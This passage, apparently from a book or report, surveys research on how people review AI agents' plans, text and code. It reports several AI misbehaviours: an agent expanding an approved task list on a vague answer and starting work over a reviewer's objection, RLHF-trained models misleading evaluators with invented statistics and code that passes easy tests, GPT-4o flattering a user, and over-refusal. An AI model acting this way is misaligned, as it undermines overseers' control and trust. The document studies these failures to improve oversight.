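Some teams ask for far more than a short plan. In spec-driven development, a developer and an agent write a specification of what the software must do, then a plan and a task list, before any code. The reviewer may have to read several documents about the same feature and then the code. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, cite practitioners who say that agents behave more reliably this way, but that planning and review take more work.

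People usually defend reviewing specifications on the grounds that mistakes take less time to fix there than in finished code. This argument is weaker when an agent can rewrite the code quickly, unless a mistake does damage before anyone notices it, for example by sending customers the wrong refunds. Suppose an engineer needs 40 minutes to read a specification, and correcting a wrong requirement takes 10 minutes at that stage but five hours once the code exists. Catching a mistake early saves 290 minutes, so reading the specification is worthwhile if she has more than a 14 per cent chance of catching one. If an agent reduces the late correction to an hour, catching the mistake early saves only 50 minutes, and she needs a chance of more than 80 per cent.

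Abdo and Brom analysed the logs of nine pieces of work in seven of their own projects, which included software, books and a research paper. They approved each document before the next stage began, and an AI reviewer checked it against a fixed list of defects. Reports survived from the first reviews of four specifications and four task lists, and in all eight the AI reviewer had found at least one defect serious enough to block approval. The most common were technical claims without evidence and subjective criteria for success. A criterion such as "The page should load quickly" reads well, but it is subjective because it doesn't specify a load time.

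Nobody independently confirmed these defects, so Abdo and Brom can't say how many were real. The logs also don't show how many of them a person would have caught. After one piece of work, the agent proposed eight lessons to remember, one at a time, and Abdo and Brom refused five. After another, they approved all the proposed lessons at once. The second set may have been better, but an experimenter could easily test whether people refuse fewer lessons when they approve in bulk.

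The number of notes was also a problem. Across the nine pieces of work, the agents left 430 notes about things they had seen but not fixed. While working on a book, they noted four times that the text never mentioned two of the figures, but nobody acted until the authors noticed the omission while reading the chapter.

An agent may change a plan after people have approved it. When the authors gave a vague answer to a question about replacing some figures, the main agent took it as consent and added four tasks to a list they had already approved. The AI reviewer objected that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the main agent edited them and started work within two minutes. The authors later ordered it to undo the replacement.

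### Reading for what is missing

A specification also gives the reviewer something to compare a plan with. Suppose an agent proposes these eight steps for moving the insurance company's refund records to a new database table:

1. Find all the code that uses the old table.
2. Create the new table.
3. Pause refund payments.
4. Copy every record to the new table.
5. Check that the two tables have the same number of records and the same total value.
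6. Switch the code to the new table and run the tests.
7. Delete the old table.
8. Resume payments and report the results.

The engineer first reads the plan for its wording. Every step is clear, the order makes sense, and the plan includes a check on the copying. She could approve it in two minutes. Then she looks for the steps that meet each requirement on the company's list.

| Requirement | Steps that meet it |
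|---|---|
| No refunds go out during the move | 3 and 8 |
| Every record reaches the new table | 4 and 5 |
| Other programs that use the records keep working | 1 and 6 |
| The company can restore the old table for 30 days | None |

The plan is missing a backup before step 7. She examined all eight steps closely on her first reading but had little chance of noticing the omission, because the fault wasn't in any of them. In the equation *d* = *e* × *r*, *e* was 1 but *r* was close to zero. Reading more slowly wouldn't have helped much, but starting from the requirements helped because it gave her an empty row to notice.

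The method depends on the list of requirements. If the engineer asks the same agent to write it, the agent may leave out the backup there too. She could also miss a wrong assumption, such as that the old table holds every refund. Step 4 copies every record in that table, but if one department keeps its refunds in a spreadsheet, only someone who knows about the spreadsheet will object.

### Interfaces that show the whole project

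*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) puts a diagram next to the chat window to help people see how an agent's work fits into a project. The diagram divides the software into a few parts, labelled by what they do, with arrows showing how they work together. Parts blink while the agent works on them, and those it has changed stay highlighted until the next request.

Sixteen developers used an AI agent to make three successive changes to a text-formatting program. Eight had a diagram as well as the chat, and eight had only the chat. They then answered questions about the features they had requested. The median score was 6.0 out of 16 with the diagram and 5.5 without it, so the diagram made little difference to the main result.

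The two groups each earned 44 points on these questions but seemed to know different things. The diagram group earned 37 points for explaining how parts of the program were related and 7 for locating code, while the chat group earned 27 and 17. Knowing how parts are related is probably more useful for finding conflicts between distant pieces of code, and it is easier to search for a location than for a relationship. The chat group also slowed down more in the later tasks. With only eight people in each group, these differences may not hold up, and an AI model graded the answers without an independent human grader.

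All eight participants who used the diagram admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. The diagram highlighted the affected parts after 19 of the agent's edits, but participants opened or searched for one of those parts before their next request only nine times. They could see that the supplied tests were passing, so they had little reason to look further. Chou and colleagues hadn't planted any faults, so the study can't show whether the diagram helps people find them.

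A simpler change would be to show what a step will do before the person approves it. Wu et al. suggest that permission prompts list the files an action will touch. He et al. suggest displaying the agent's predicted action next to each step of a plan. Neither team has tested its idea, but He et al.'s display would have shown participants in the currency task only one action next to a step with two transactions.

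## Human ratings, and models trained on them

The insurance engineer's AI-written reports may be long and tidy partly because people who rated earlier AI answers preferred them that way. Developers ask people to rate models' answers, then train the models to produce answers that score well, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters reward length and polish whether or not the content is right, models trained this way will give reviewers longer and more polished output.

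### From a rater's taste to a model's habit

RLHF starts with pairs of answers. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

exp(score of A) ÷ (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)).

The developers then adjust the original model so that its answers get higher scores. A penalty keeps the model from changing too much from its earlier behaviour.

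The last step can turn a weak preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time, or at odds of 1.5 to 1. An accurate reward model then scores the longer answer 0.405 points higher, since exp(0.405) = 1.5. If training reached its theoretical optimum, the odds of the model writing the longer answer would rise by a factor of exp(0.405 ÷ λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.04, that factor is about 25,000, and a model that used to write both versions equally often would almost never write the short one. With λ at 0.12, it would still write the long one 97 per cent of the time. Real training stops short of the optimum but shifts the model in the same direction.

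Both values of λ come from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which measured how much of the gain in reward came from length. The researchers trained small models on three sets of preferences and sorted the answers into groups of nearly equal length, so any gain within a group had to come from something other than length. The lengths below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

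| Source of the preferences | Average length before | Average length after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| People comparing answers to questions | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Upvotes on a technical forum | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| Automatically generated preferences | 59 | 94 | 27% |

The forum answers were already close to the length limit before training, so the model had little room to gain reward by writing more.

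Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. On the first set of questions, the resulting model beat the original in 56 per cent of comparisons, compared with 58 per cent for the model trained with ordinary RLHF. AI systems imitating human raters made these comparisons and may themselves be biased towards length. *Style Outweighs Substance* finds that the preferences of AI judges don't correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model behaves.

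The raters seem to have favoured longer answers only slightly, and the reward model amplified that preference. When the researchers balanced the first set so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, a new reward model trained on it predicted the raters' choices 52.6 per cent of the time, down from 61.5. Guessing would have scored 50, so the first reward model had probably learned mostly to favour longer answers.

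Models can also become wordier without raters. In an experiment that rewarded a model only for correct answers to maths problems, its solutions grew longer because it started solving each problem in several ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that companies now train models for many goals besides pleasing raters. Raters' taste probably contributes to the length of AI output, but experiments on small models from 2023 can't show how much of a current coding agent's wordiness it explains.

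### What raters overlook

Raters may also miss errors because an answer sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of online workers to give AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides an overall score from 1 to 5. Another group checked the same texts for ten types of error. A refusal to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the request said lowered it much less.

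The workers also had trouble judging facts separately from everything else. When the researchers showed them an answer to a different question, the workers rightly marked it as irrelevant but also as less factual, although their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Reviewers who fill in a checklist may also let one overall impression decide several of the boxes.

Hosking and colleagues then told the models to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly. They checked 300 of the answers themselves and compared their findings with the workers'. The workers found too few factual errors overall, and missed more of them in the assertive answers. The workers also thought the cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer.

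Telling a model to sound cautious changes the content of its answers as well as their tone, which complicates this comparison. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The researchers also knew what they hoped to find when they checked the answers, and they acknowledge that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased. Still, the workers' mistake about the cautious answers is hard to explain unless they were judging facts partly by tone.

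Assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, so RLHF could make models more assertive. Llama 2, trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. That is only one model, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

### Taking length and formatting out of a ranking

Chatbot Arena was a website where visitors asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed models and voted for one. The votes produced a widely cited ranking of models. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind the site estimated how much of a model's rank came from its style. In plain form, its equation is

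log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + (style weights × style differences).

The original ranking used only the first bracket. The second part covers four features: length, headings, bold text and lists. LMSYS measured a difference in length as

(length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B).

A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then rescaled the four measures so that their weights could be compared. Length had a weight of 0.249, lists 0.031, headings 0.024 and bold text 0.019.

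Suppose model A beats model B in 53 per cent of votes, which is a log-odds of 0.12, and A's answers are longer by one unit on the rescaled measure. The extra length adds 0.249 to A's log-odds, so the difference in strength is 0.12 − 0.249 = −0.129. If their answers were the same length, A would win 47 per cent of votes and rank below B.

GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, ranked sixth on the LMSYS leaderboard, while Anthropic's much larger Claude 3 Opus ranked sixteenth. When LMSYS accounted for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini fell to eleventh and Claude 3 Opus rose to tenth.

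Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* looked at individual votes, particularly those between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It noted GPT-4o-mini's distinctive lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused slightly too many requests. Refusals are usually short and have no headings, so some of the apparent preference for long answers may be a dislike of refusals.

Longer answers may be better, for example because they include the reasoning. If so, the adjustment unfairly lowers the scores of models that write them. LMSYS said it would need randomised trials to settle this. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, but Arena, as the site is now called, says this analysis is also observational.

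### Citations that don't support the claim

A later version of the site tested AI systems that search the web and cite what they find. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes over seven weeks in spring 2025 and analysed them with the same kind of equation. Voters again preferred longer answers, but less than half as strongly when they only wanted to look up a fact. They also preferred answers that cited more sources.

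For about 800 conversations, the researchers had an AI model open the cited pages and decide whether each one supported the claim attached to it. Citations that supported their claims had a weight of 0.285, and irrelevant citations 0.273. A model with a one-unit advantage in either kind would win about 57 per cent of votes against an otherwise equal model. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

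A reader can't tell a supporting citation from an irrelevant one without opening the page, so the near-equal weights are what we would expect if most voters didn't open the pages. In the experiment with the imaginary AI system Theta, genuine sources made people more confident even though most never opened one. The votes Miroyan and colleagues analysed suggest that irrelevant sources impress people about as much, but this evidence is correlational, and answers with more citations may also have covered more material.

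If developers train models on votes like these, the training rewards adding citations but gives little reward for citing the right page. The engineer might then receive a report with a footnote on every claim and have to open the sources to find out which footnotes support their claims.

### How a vote differs from a review

These voters compared two answers without having to approve either, so they could pick the more attractive of two wrong ones without consequences. The engineer judges a single item, can send it back, and will have to explain herself if customers get the wrong refunds. Miroyan and colleagues treat the winning answer as the one that suited the person who asked, not necessarily the correct one. Experts who judged 100 of the same pairs agreed with the voters 68 per cent of the time, excluding ties.

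Votes are good evidence of what people like at a glance and of what a model trained on those votes will learn to produce. They don't measure how many faults a responsible reviewer would miss in that model's output. Researchers have to measure that by giving people the output and asking whether it is correct.

### Training for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks. In one, 35 people recruited online had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, with a model arguing for one of them. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it with their own tests. Participants earned more for correct judgements but had no lasting responsibility for the outcome.

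For each task, the researchers used a model from before RLHF and one or more from after it. For question answering, they trained one model with a reward model built for that task and another with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually tried only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

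| Task | Wrong judgements, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People evaluating the first model were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers. Participants approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although training had barely improved the models' accuracy.

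The participants put at least as much effort into reviewing the output after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both cases. They spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. As in Atlassian's experiment with polished proposals, they spent more time but found fewer faults.

The trained models misled people differently on the two tasks. On the questions, the models argued more consistently for wrong answers, and sometimes supported them with invented statistics or quotations taken out of context. This fits the idea that good presentation can hide errors. The trained programming model, however, wrote code that was harder to read, with more complex logic and fewer separate functions. Participants who couldn't follow the code relied on their own weak tests, which wrong programs often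 passed, so polish had little to do with their mistakes.

Wen and colleagues' models were small, with about seven billion parameters each, and are now old. The time limits were also tight. Participants had three minutes to check a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and someone with an hour might have caught the invented quotations. The experiment most closely resembles review by an overloaded person who has to decide quickly.

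In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection. They examined the code and concluded that much of the result may be due to major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and very easy for a model to exploit. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim.

Their criticism mainly concerns where the misleading outputs came from. Unless the bugs also affected the human evaluations, people did approve more of the wrong answers they saw. It is now uncertain whether ordinary RLHF produces such answers. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one experiment, so the other results could still be correct, but the figures in the table are not reliable evidence of RLHF's normal effect.

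The critics don't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely flattering. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." An outsider can spot flattery more easily than a well-argued wrong answer to a technical question.

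### Training models to be easier to check

Developers could instead reward a model for answers that a weaker judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They call an output legible if a reader can follow it well enough to notice any errors. A polished answer may not be legible in this sense, because it can look right even when it is wrong.

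In one experiment, rewarding a model only for correct answers made it wordier. Paid workers had 45 seconds to judge each of its solutions to school maths problems. As the model's training went on, the workers became slower and less accurate. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still correct.

To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between two models. The larger model, the prover, writes solutions and earns a reward when the smaller model, the verifier, accepts them. The solutions must be correct when the prover is in its helpful role and wrong when it is in its sneaky role. The researchers then train a new verifier on both kinds of solution, using problems with known answers, and start another round. Over several rounds, the verifier becomes harder to fool, and the helpful prover has to write solutions that pass a better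 check.

Although the workers took no part in this training, they judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, they found these solutions as easy to judge as those the model had written before the training, and the model was solving many more problems. Theory predicts that judgments become faster and more accurate when output takes less effort to check. These results are evidence of both improvements in people, though the workers had only 45 seconds per solution.

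The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It failed when the verifier was ten times smaller than that range or as large as the prover.

The method also trains a model to deceive. The sneaky solutions became subtler with each round, and the workers got worse at spotting the errors in them, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws. A company using the method would have to ensure that its customers only got answers from the model in its helpful role. The company could also use the sneaky solutions to train AI systems that criticise other models' work.

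The bigger drawback was lower accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the legible model's score at about 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax, and thought it might be larger than necessary because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation to the reader.

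Kim and Lee therefore split the job between two models. A solver works out the answer in any way it can, and a translator rewrites the solution to make it easier to check, without changing the answer. In their test, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9 per cent of the time, compared with 22.3 per cent for a single model trained roughly as Kirchner and colleagues had done. The translated solutions became shorter and more structured as training progressed, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check them more accurately.

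The solver was wrong 43 per cent of the time, and the translator had to keep its wrong answers. A clear explanation of a wrong answer can expose the mistake, but it can also make the answer more persuasive. Kim and Lee tried to prevent the latter by penalising the translator when it made a wrong answer more convincing than usual. Only an experiment with human reviewers can show whether the penalty was enough.

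Both methods need training problems with known answers, which are easy to find in school maths. There is no answer key for whether an insurance company should replace its claims software, so it would be hard to train a model this way to write more checkable reports or plans. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained to write checkable solutions will also do so in subjects without answer keys, but they trained on only one set of problems and didn't test this.

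Code is the most promising of the three because tests can check whether a program is correct, but the tests would have to be thorough. Wen and colleagues trained a model by rewarding programs that passed just two easy tests, and the resulting model wrote incorrect programs that were good at passing easy tests.

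## Records of code review in open-source projects and companies

Most experiments on code review last an hour or two, and the participants never have to deal with the code afterwards. Companies and open-source projects have years of records of reviews by people who do. Researchers can use these records to see how large the changes were, how long they waited, who commented and who approved, and how all of this shifted once agents were writing much of the code. They can't calculate a detection rate, because nobody planted faults in the code.

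### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 of the company's developers through 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

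By April 2026 the average active developer at one company was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company had labelled about 90 per cent of new pull requests as AI-written. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a substantive review, in which a human wrote at least one comment, fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while silent approvals stayed at around half. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

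These percentages hide an increase in the number of commented reviews. For every 1,000 pull requests that the company had before, it later had 3,100, which divide roughly like this:

| What human reviewers did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Commented | 390 | 650 |
| Approved silently | 500 | 1,460 |
| Nothing on record | 110 | 990 |

Reviewers as a group commented on two-thirds more pull requests than before, but there were also 50% more reviewers, so each commented on about the same number. He and colleagues found the same pattern for the median reviewer, who wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. They also report that the load per reviewer doubled, but that figure includes pull requests no human reviewed. Without those, the load rose to about 1.6 times its earlier level.

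Reviewers were probably limited both by a shortage of time and by what reviewing took away from their own work. The number of reviews with comments stayed level while the work piled up, as one would expect of people at their limit, but a working month surely has room for more than three commented reviews. Reviewers also had their own code to write, and the company's target counted merged pull requests, so an hour spent on a colleague's code didn't add to the reviewer's own count.

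Length is a weaker explanation. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share of a developer's pull requests with at least 500 lines rose from 10 to 14 per cent on average. A reviewer reading 5 lines a minute, the rate assumed for the insurance engineer, would need about 12 minutes for 61 lines. Half of the pull requests in April 2026 had 61 lines or fewer, yet humans commented on only about a fifth of all pull requests that month.

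He and colleagues also measured the time from first commit within which 90% of the company's merged pull requests were finished. It peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For pull requests with a substantive review, it rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak of 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because fewer changes went through close review, and late in the period the company had begun approving some changes automatically. The improvement therefore does not show that the backlog was cleared.

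### How AI-written changes can get more comments while comments decline

He and colleagues also compared pull requests that carried the company's AI label with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was announced, the AI-labelled pull requests drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to the end. They were no less likely to get a human review and didn't go through more rounds of revision.

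This is consistent with the decline in commented reviews, because the 9 per cent difference comes from comparing changes within the same month, not across months. Suppose that other changes get 1 comment each on average at first and AI-labelled ones get 1.09. If both averages halve over the next year, to 0.5 and 0.545, AI-labelled changes still get 9 per cent more comments. Whatever discouraged commenting across the whole company, such as the queue or the arrival of AI reviewers, doesn't affect a comparison within a single month.

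The adjustment for size also matters because AI-labelled pull requests were larger, with a median of 66 lines compared with 41 for the others. An AI-labelled pull request could get more comments than an unlabelled one of the same length, but fewer comments per line than the typical unlabelled one, which was shorter.

The extra 20 per cent of review time includes waiting as well as reading. He and colleagues interpret the increase in comments without an increase in revisions as a sign that reviewers were more engaged. But some of the extra comments may have been instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a test. The researchers excluded comments written by bots, but instructions written by people to bots would still count as human comments.

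This comparison is the closest test in these records of how polish affects review when length is equal. AI-labelled changes got more comments and went through more slowly than the same author's other work, which is evidence against tidy AI code making reviewers much less careful. The evidence is not very strong, because developers chose which tasks to give to the AI, and by the end the tenth of changes without the label may have been unusual work. A slow review can also be a poor one, since Atlassian's reviewers spent longer on the polished proposal but reported fewer of its flaws.

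### Larger changes and fewer comments per line

Bodkin and colleagues measured reviews in 2,135 open-source repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI, and compared the first three months of 2024 with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. Regular contributors submitted more code in the later period, with a median increase of 183 per cent.

The share of pull requests with a human review barely changed. It stayed at about 80 per cent where the researchers detected no AI use, and was typically 8 percentage points lower where they did. Weighting repositories by their number of regular contributors instead of pull requests removes this gap, so it probably comes from a few very busy repositories. Comments per thousand lines, however, fell steeply. By June 2026 the rate was 46 per cent of its early-2024 level for changes without detected AI use and 36 per cent for changes with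 it.

Dividing the researchers' monthly totals by the number of reviewed pull requests helps to explain the fall:

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lines per pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

In June 2026, reviewers wrote almost the same number of comments on a pull request whether or not it showed signs of AI. They wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests only because those were longer. Comments per thousand lines had fallen since early 2024, partly because comments per pull request fell by about a quarter and otherwise because pull requests grew longer. On a logarithmic scale, the growth in length explains about two-thirds of the fall for pull requests without detected AI and three-quarters for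 those with it.

Average size is sensitive to outliers, though. Bodkin and colleagues counted up to 20,000 lines per pull request and didn't exclude generated files or files copied from other projects. A few giant pull requests full of such files would raise the average and lower the comment rate, even if reviewers behaved no differently.

Comments per line tend to fall with size anyway, even if people read with the same care. Some comments concern the change as a whole, such as "where are the tests?", and a reviewer makes them once however long the change is. If a change of *n* lines attracts *a* comments of this kind on average, plus *b* for each line, then

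comments per thousand lines = 1,000 × (*a* + *b* × *n*) ÷ *n*.

With *a* at 0.8 and *b* at 0.001, a reviewer who reads every line equally closely produces these figures:

| Lines changed | Comments | Comments per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.85 | 17 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4,000 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

Measured by comments per line, a reviewer seems to give a 1,000-line change about a ninth of the attention she gives a 50-line one. Repeated faults also make large changes look less closely reviewed, because a reviewer who sees one mistake in thirty places usually mentions it once. Comments per line will therefore fall as changes get larger, whether or not anyone is skimming, so a claim that attention collapses above some number of lines needs better evidence.

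Better evidence could come from where comments fall within a change. A reviewer who runs out of patience leaves more comments on the first files than on the last, a pattern that Fregnan and colleagues found in Java projects. Repeating their analysis separately for changes of 100, 500 and 2,000 lines would show whether attention fades more in longer changes.

The formula predicts that larger changes attract more comments each, but the larger changes in the data from Bodkin and colleagues attracted fewer, so the formula can't fully explain that data. Reviewers may have been reading less. The code may also have improved, the added lines may have been mostly generated files, or AI reviewers may have raised the obvious points first, leaving people with less to add.

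Comments became rarer both on changes with traces of AI and on those without, which suggests that volume matters as well as authorship. New projects joining the sample don't explain the decline, because 332 repositories that were active throughout show almost the same one. However, the researchers identified AI use by looking for signatures that tools leave in saved changes, account names and branch names, and some popular tools leave none by default. They detected AI in 17 per cent of pull requests by the end, and call this a minimum. The company with the doubling target labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-written in the same spring. If many of the "no AI detected" changes were AI-written, the similarity of the two groups is less surprising and is weak evidence about the effect of authorship.

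The clearest sign that volume strains review comes from 42 accounts that Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, each of which merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. Humans reviewed about half of these accounts' merged pull requests in early 2024 but only a fifth in June 2026. In repositories active throughout, the rate was steadier, at around 40 per cent. Only 3 to 7 per cent of fleet pull requests had any human comment on a line of code. The researchers didn't examine what the pull requests contained, and routine updates may not need much comment. But these accounts' share of all merged pull requests tripled, from about 5 to 15 per cent.

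### Who reviews an agent's pull request

Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61 per cent had no recorded review, 23 per cent had been reviewed only by AI systems, and the remaining 16 per cent had a recorded review by a human.

The low overall rate of human review for agents' pull requests seems to reflect where agents work more than how people treat them. Because some projects review very little of anything, Duma and colleagues also compared agents with people inside the same projects. In projects with pull requests from both, a human took part in reviewing 30.1 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 30.8 per cent of the people's. In the remaining projects, which had no human-written pull requests in the sample, the figure for agents works out at about 10 per cent. Many of these projects may belong to a single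 developer who directs an agent and merges the result, with no colleague to review it.

In the shared projects, humans were involved in the same share of agents' and people's pull requests, but their comments differed. On agents' pull requests, 26 per cent of human comments were orders to an AI agent, compared with 1.6 per cent on people's. Without these orders and the commands to other automated tools, agents' pull requests received an average of 0.43 human comments each, about 40 per cent fewer than the 0.74 on people's. The remaining comments still include remarks such as "thanks", and the comparison does not adjust for the size of the changes.

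A reviewer who gives an agent an order may still have read the code closely. Someone who writes "handle the case where the customer has no address" has found a fault, and phrases it as an instruction because the author is a machine. But a reviewer can write "fix the failing test" without reading the code. Duma and colleagues sorted comments by their wording, looking for an agent's name together with a verb such as "fix" or "run", so their method can't distinguish between these two kinds of comment.

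This conflicts with He and colleagues, who found slightly more human comments on AI-labelled work, but the two studies make different comparisons. In the company, a named engineer is responsible for every AI-written change, and the study compares those changes with the same engineer's other changes of similar size. In the open-source projects, the agent itself is the author, and the study compares its work with that of whoever else contributed. A reviewer may be more willing to discuss code with a colleague than with a program.

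Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, analysed 33,228 merged pull requests from vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models. Comments per pull request rose from 0.87 to 3.63 in vLLM and from 0.74 to 2.81 in SGLang, while the median change stayed at about 20 added lines in two files.

Li and colleagues' findings differ from those of Bodkin and colleagues partly because the two studies counted different comments. Li and colleagues counted remarks in the general discussion below a pull request, where bots also post, and left out comments attached to lines of code. Bodkin and colleagues counted only human comments attached to lines. A project can easily have more general discussion and fewer human comments on lines of code. Li and colleagues estimate that bots wrote about 15 per cent of the recent comments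 they counted, which would still leave vLLM with 3.5 times as many human ones as at the start. But they based that estimate largely on ten recent pull requests chosen for their many comments.

The projects had also changed a great deal. vLLM merged 38 pull requests a month in 2023 and about 800 a month from 2025, when around 40 per cent of each month's authors had never contributed before. Newcomers need more explanation than members of a small founding team, so discussion might have grown without any AI. The researchers call the growth in output overwhelmingly human-driven because bot accounts opened fewer than 0.2 per cent of the pull requests. That doesn't follow, because people submit agents' code from their own accounts, and elsewhere in the paper the researchers suggest that AI wrote a substantial part of the output. Their study shows that reports of more comments and reports of fewer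 comments can both be true of the same period.

### Letting software approve the safe changes

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that significant lines per change merged by a human rose by 105.9 per cent in a year, while changes per developer rose by 51 per cent. If both figures apply to the same work, each developer was producing about three times as much code. Meta attributes more than 80 per cent of the rise in the number of changes to agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

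Meta stopped asking humans to review every code change. Its system, RADAR, first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. A model then estimates how likely each change is to cause an incident in a live product. In the paper's example, flagging the riskiest 10 per cent of changes catches 60 per cent of those that cause incidents, so a flagged change would be 13.5 times as likely to cause one as an unflagged change. Next, an AI reviewer classifies each part of the code as safe, such as the deletion of unused code, or risky, such as a possible security hole. It approves the change only if it finds no risk and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Automated tests follow.

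Meta's rules are looser for some AI-written changes than for human ones. An agent doing a standard task with a clean record can merge a change without human review if the change is among the safest 50 per cent. A person's change must by default be among the safest 5 per cent to qualify for automated review. The difference is understandable because the agent repeats one narrow job, such as removing dead code, and Meta can check how the same job went over the previous 60 days.

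RADAR, Meta's automated review system, has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Developers reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR had picked them because they looked safe, so they should have had fewer reversals and incidents even without review. Meta would have to also send a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers to find out what the automated review adds. Adams and colleagues all work at Meta and are reporting on their own company's system.

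The case for such a system is that reviewers can spend the time they save on riskier changes. If they do, coverage and comments per line could fall across the company even though the riskier changes get a closer reading. To show this, a company would have to report review depth by level of risk instead of as an average. Similarly, He and colleagues advise deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review.

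### What happens after the merge

If shallow review lets more faults through, more changes should later need to be reversed or fixed. There was no clear sign of this at the company with the doubling target. The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier one fell slightly. Within a week of merging an AI-labelled change, authors were about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but they were also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature. The extra bug fixes therefore seem to reflect more activity in general rather than more faults.

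The revert figures are less reassuring than they look. Reverts fell as a share of pull requests, but the number per developer rose 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues also found that AI-labelled pull requests were about 6 percentage points less likely to be reverts themselves. This means that developers seldom label a reversal as AI work, but it doesn't show whether they reverse AI work less often.

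Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, traced which of 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and as many by people had introduced bugs, all from popular open-source Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as the people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. However, the agents were mostly doing repetitive, well-defined jobs, where there is less to get wrong.

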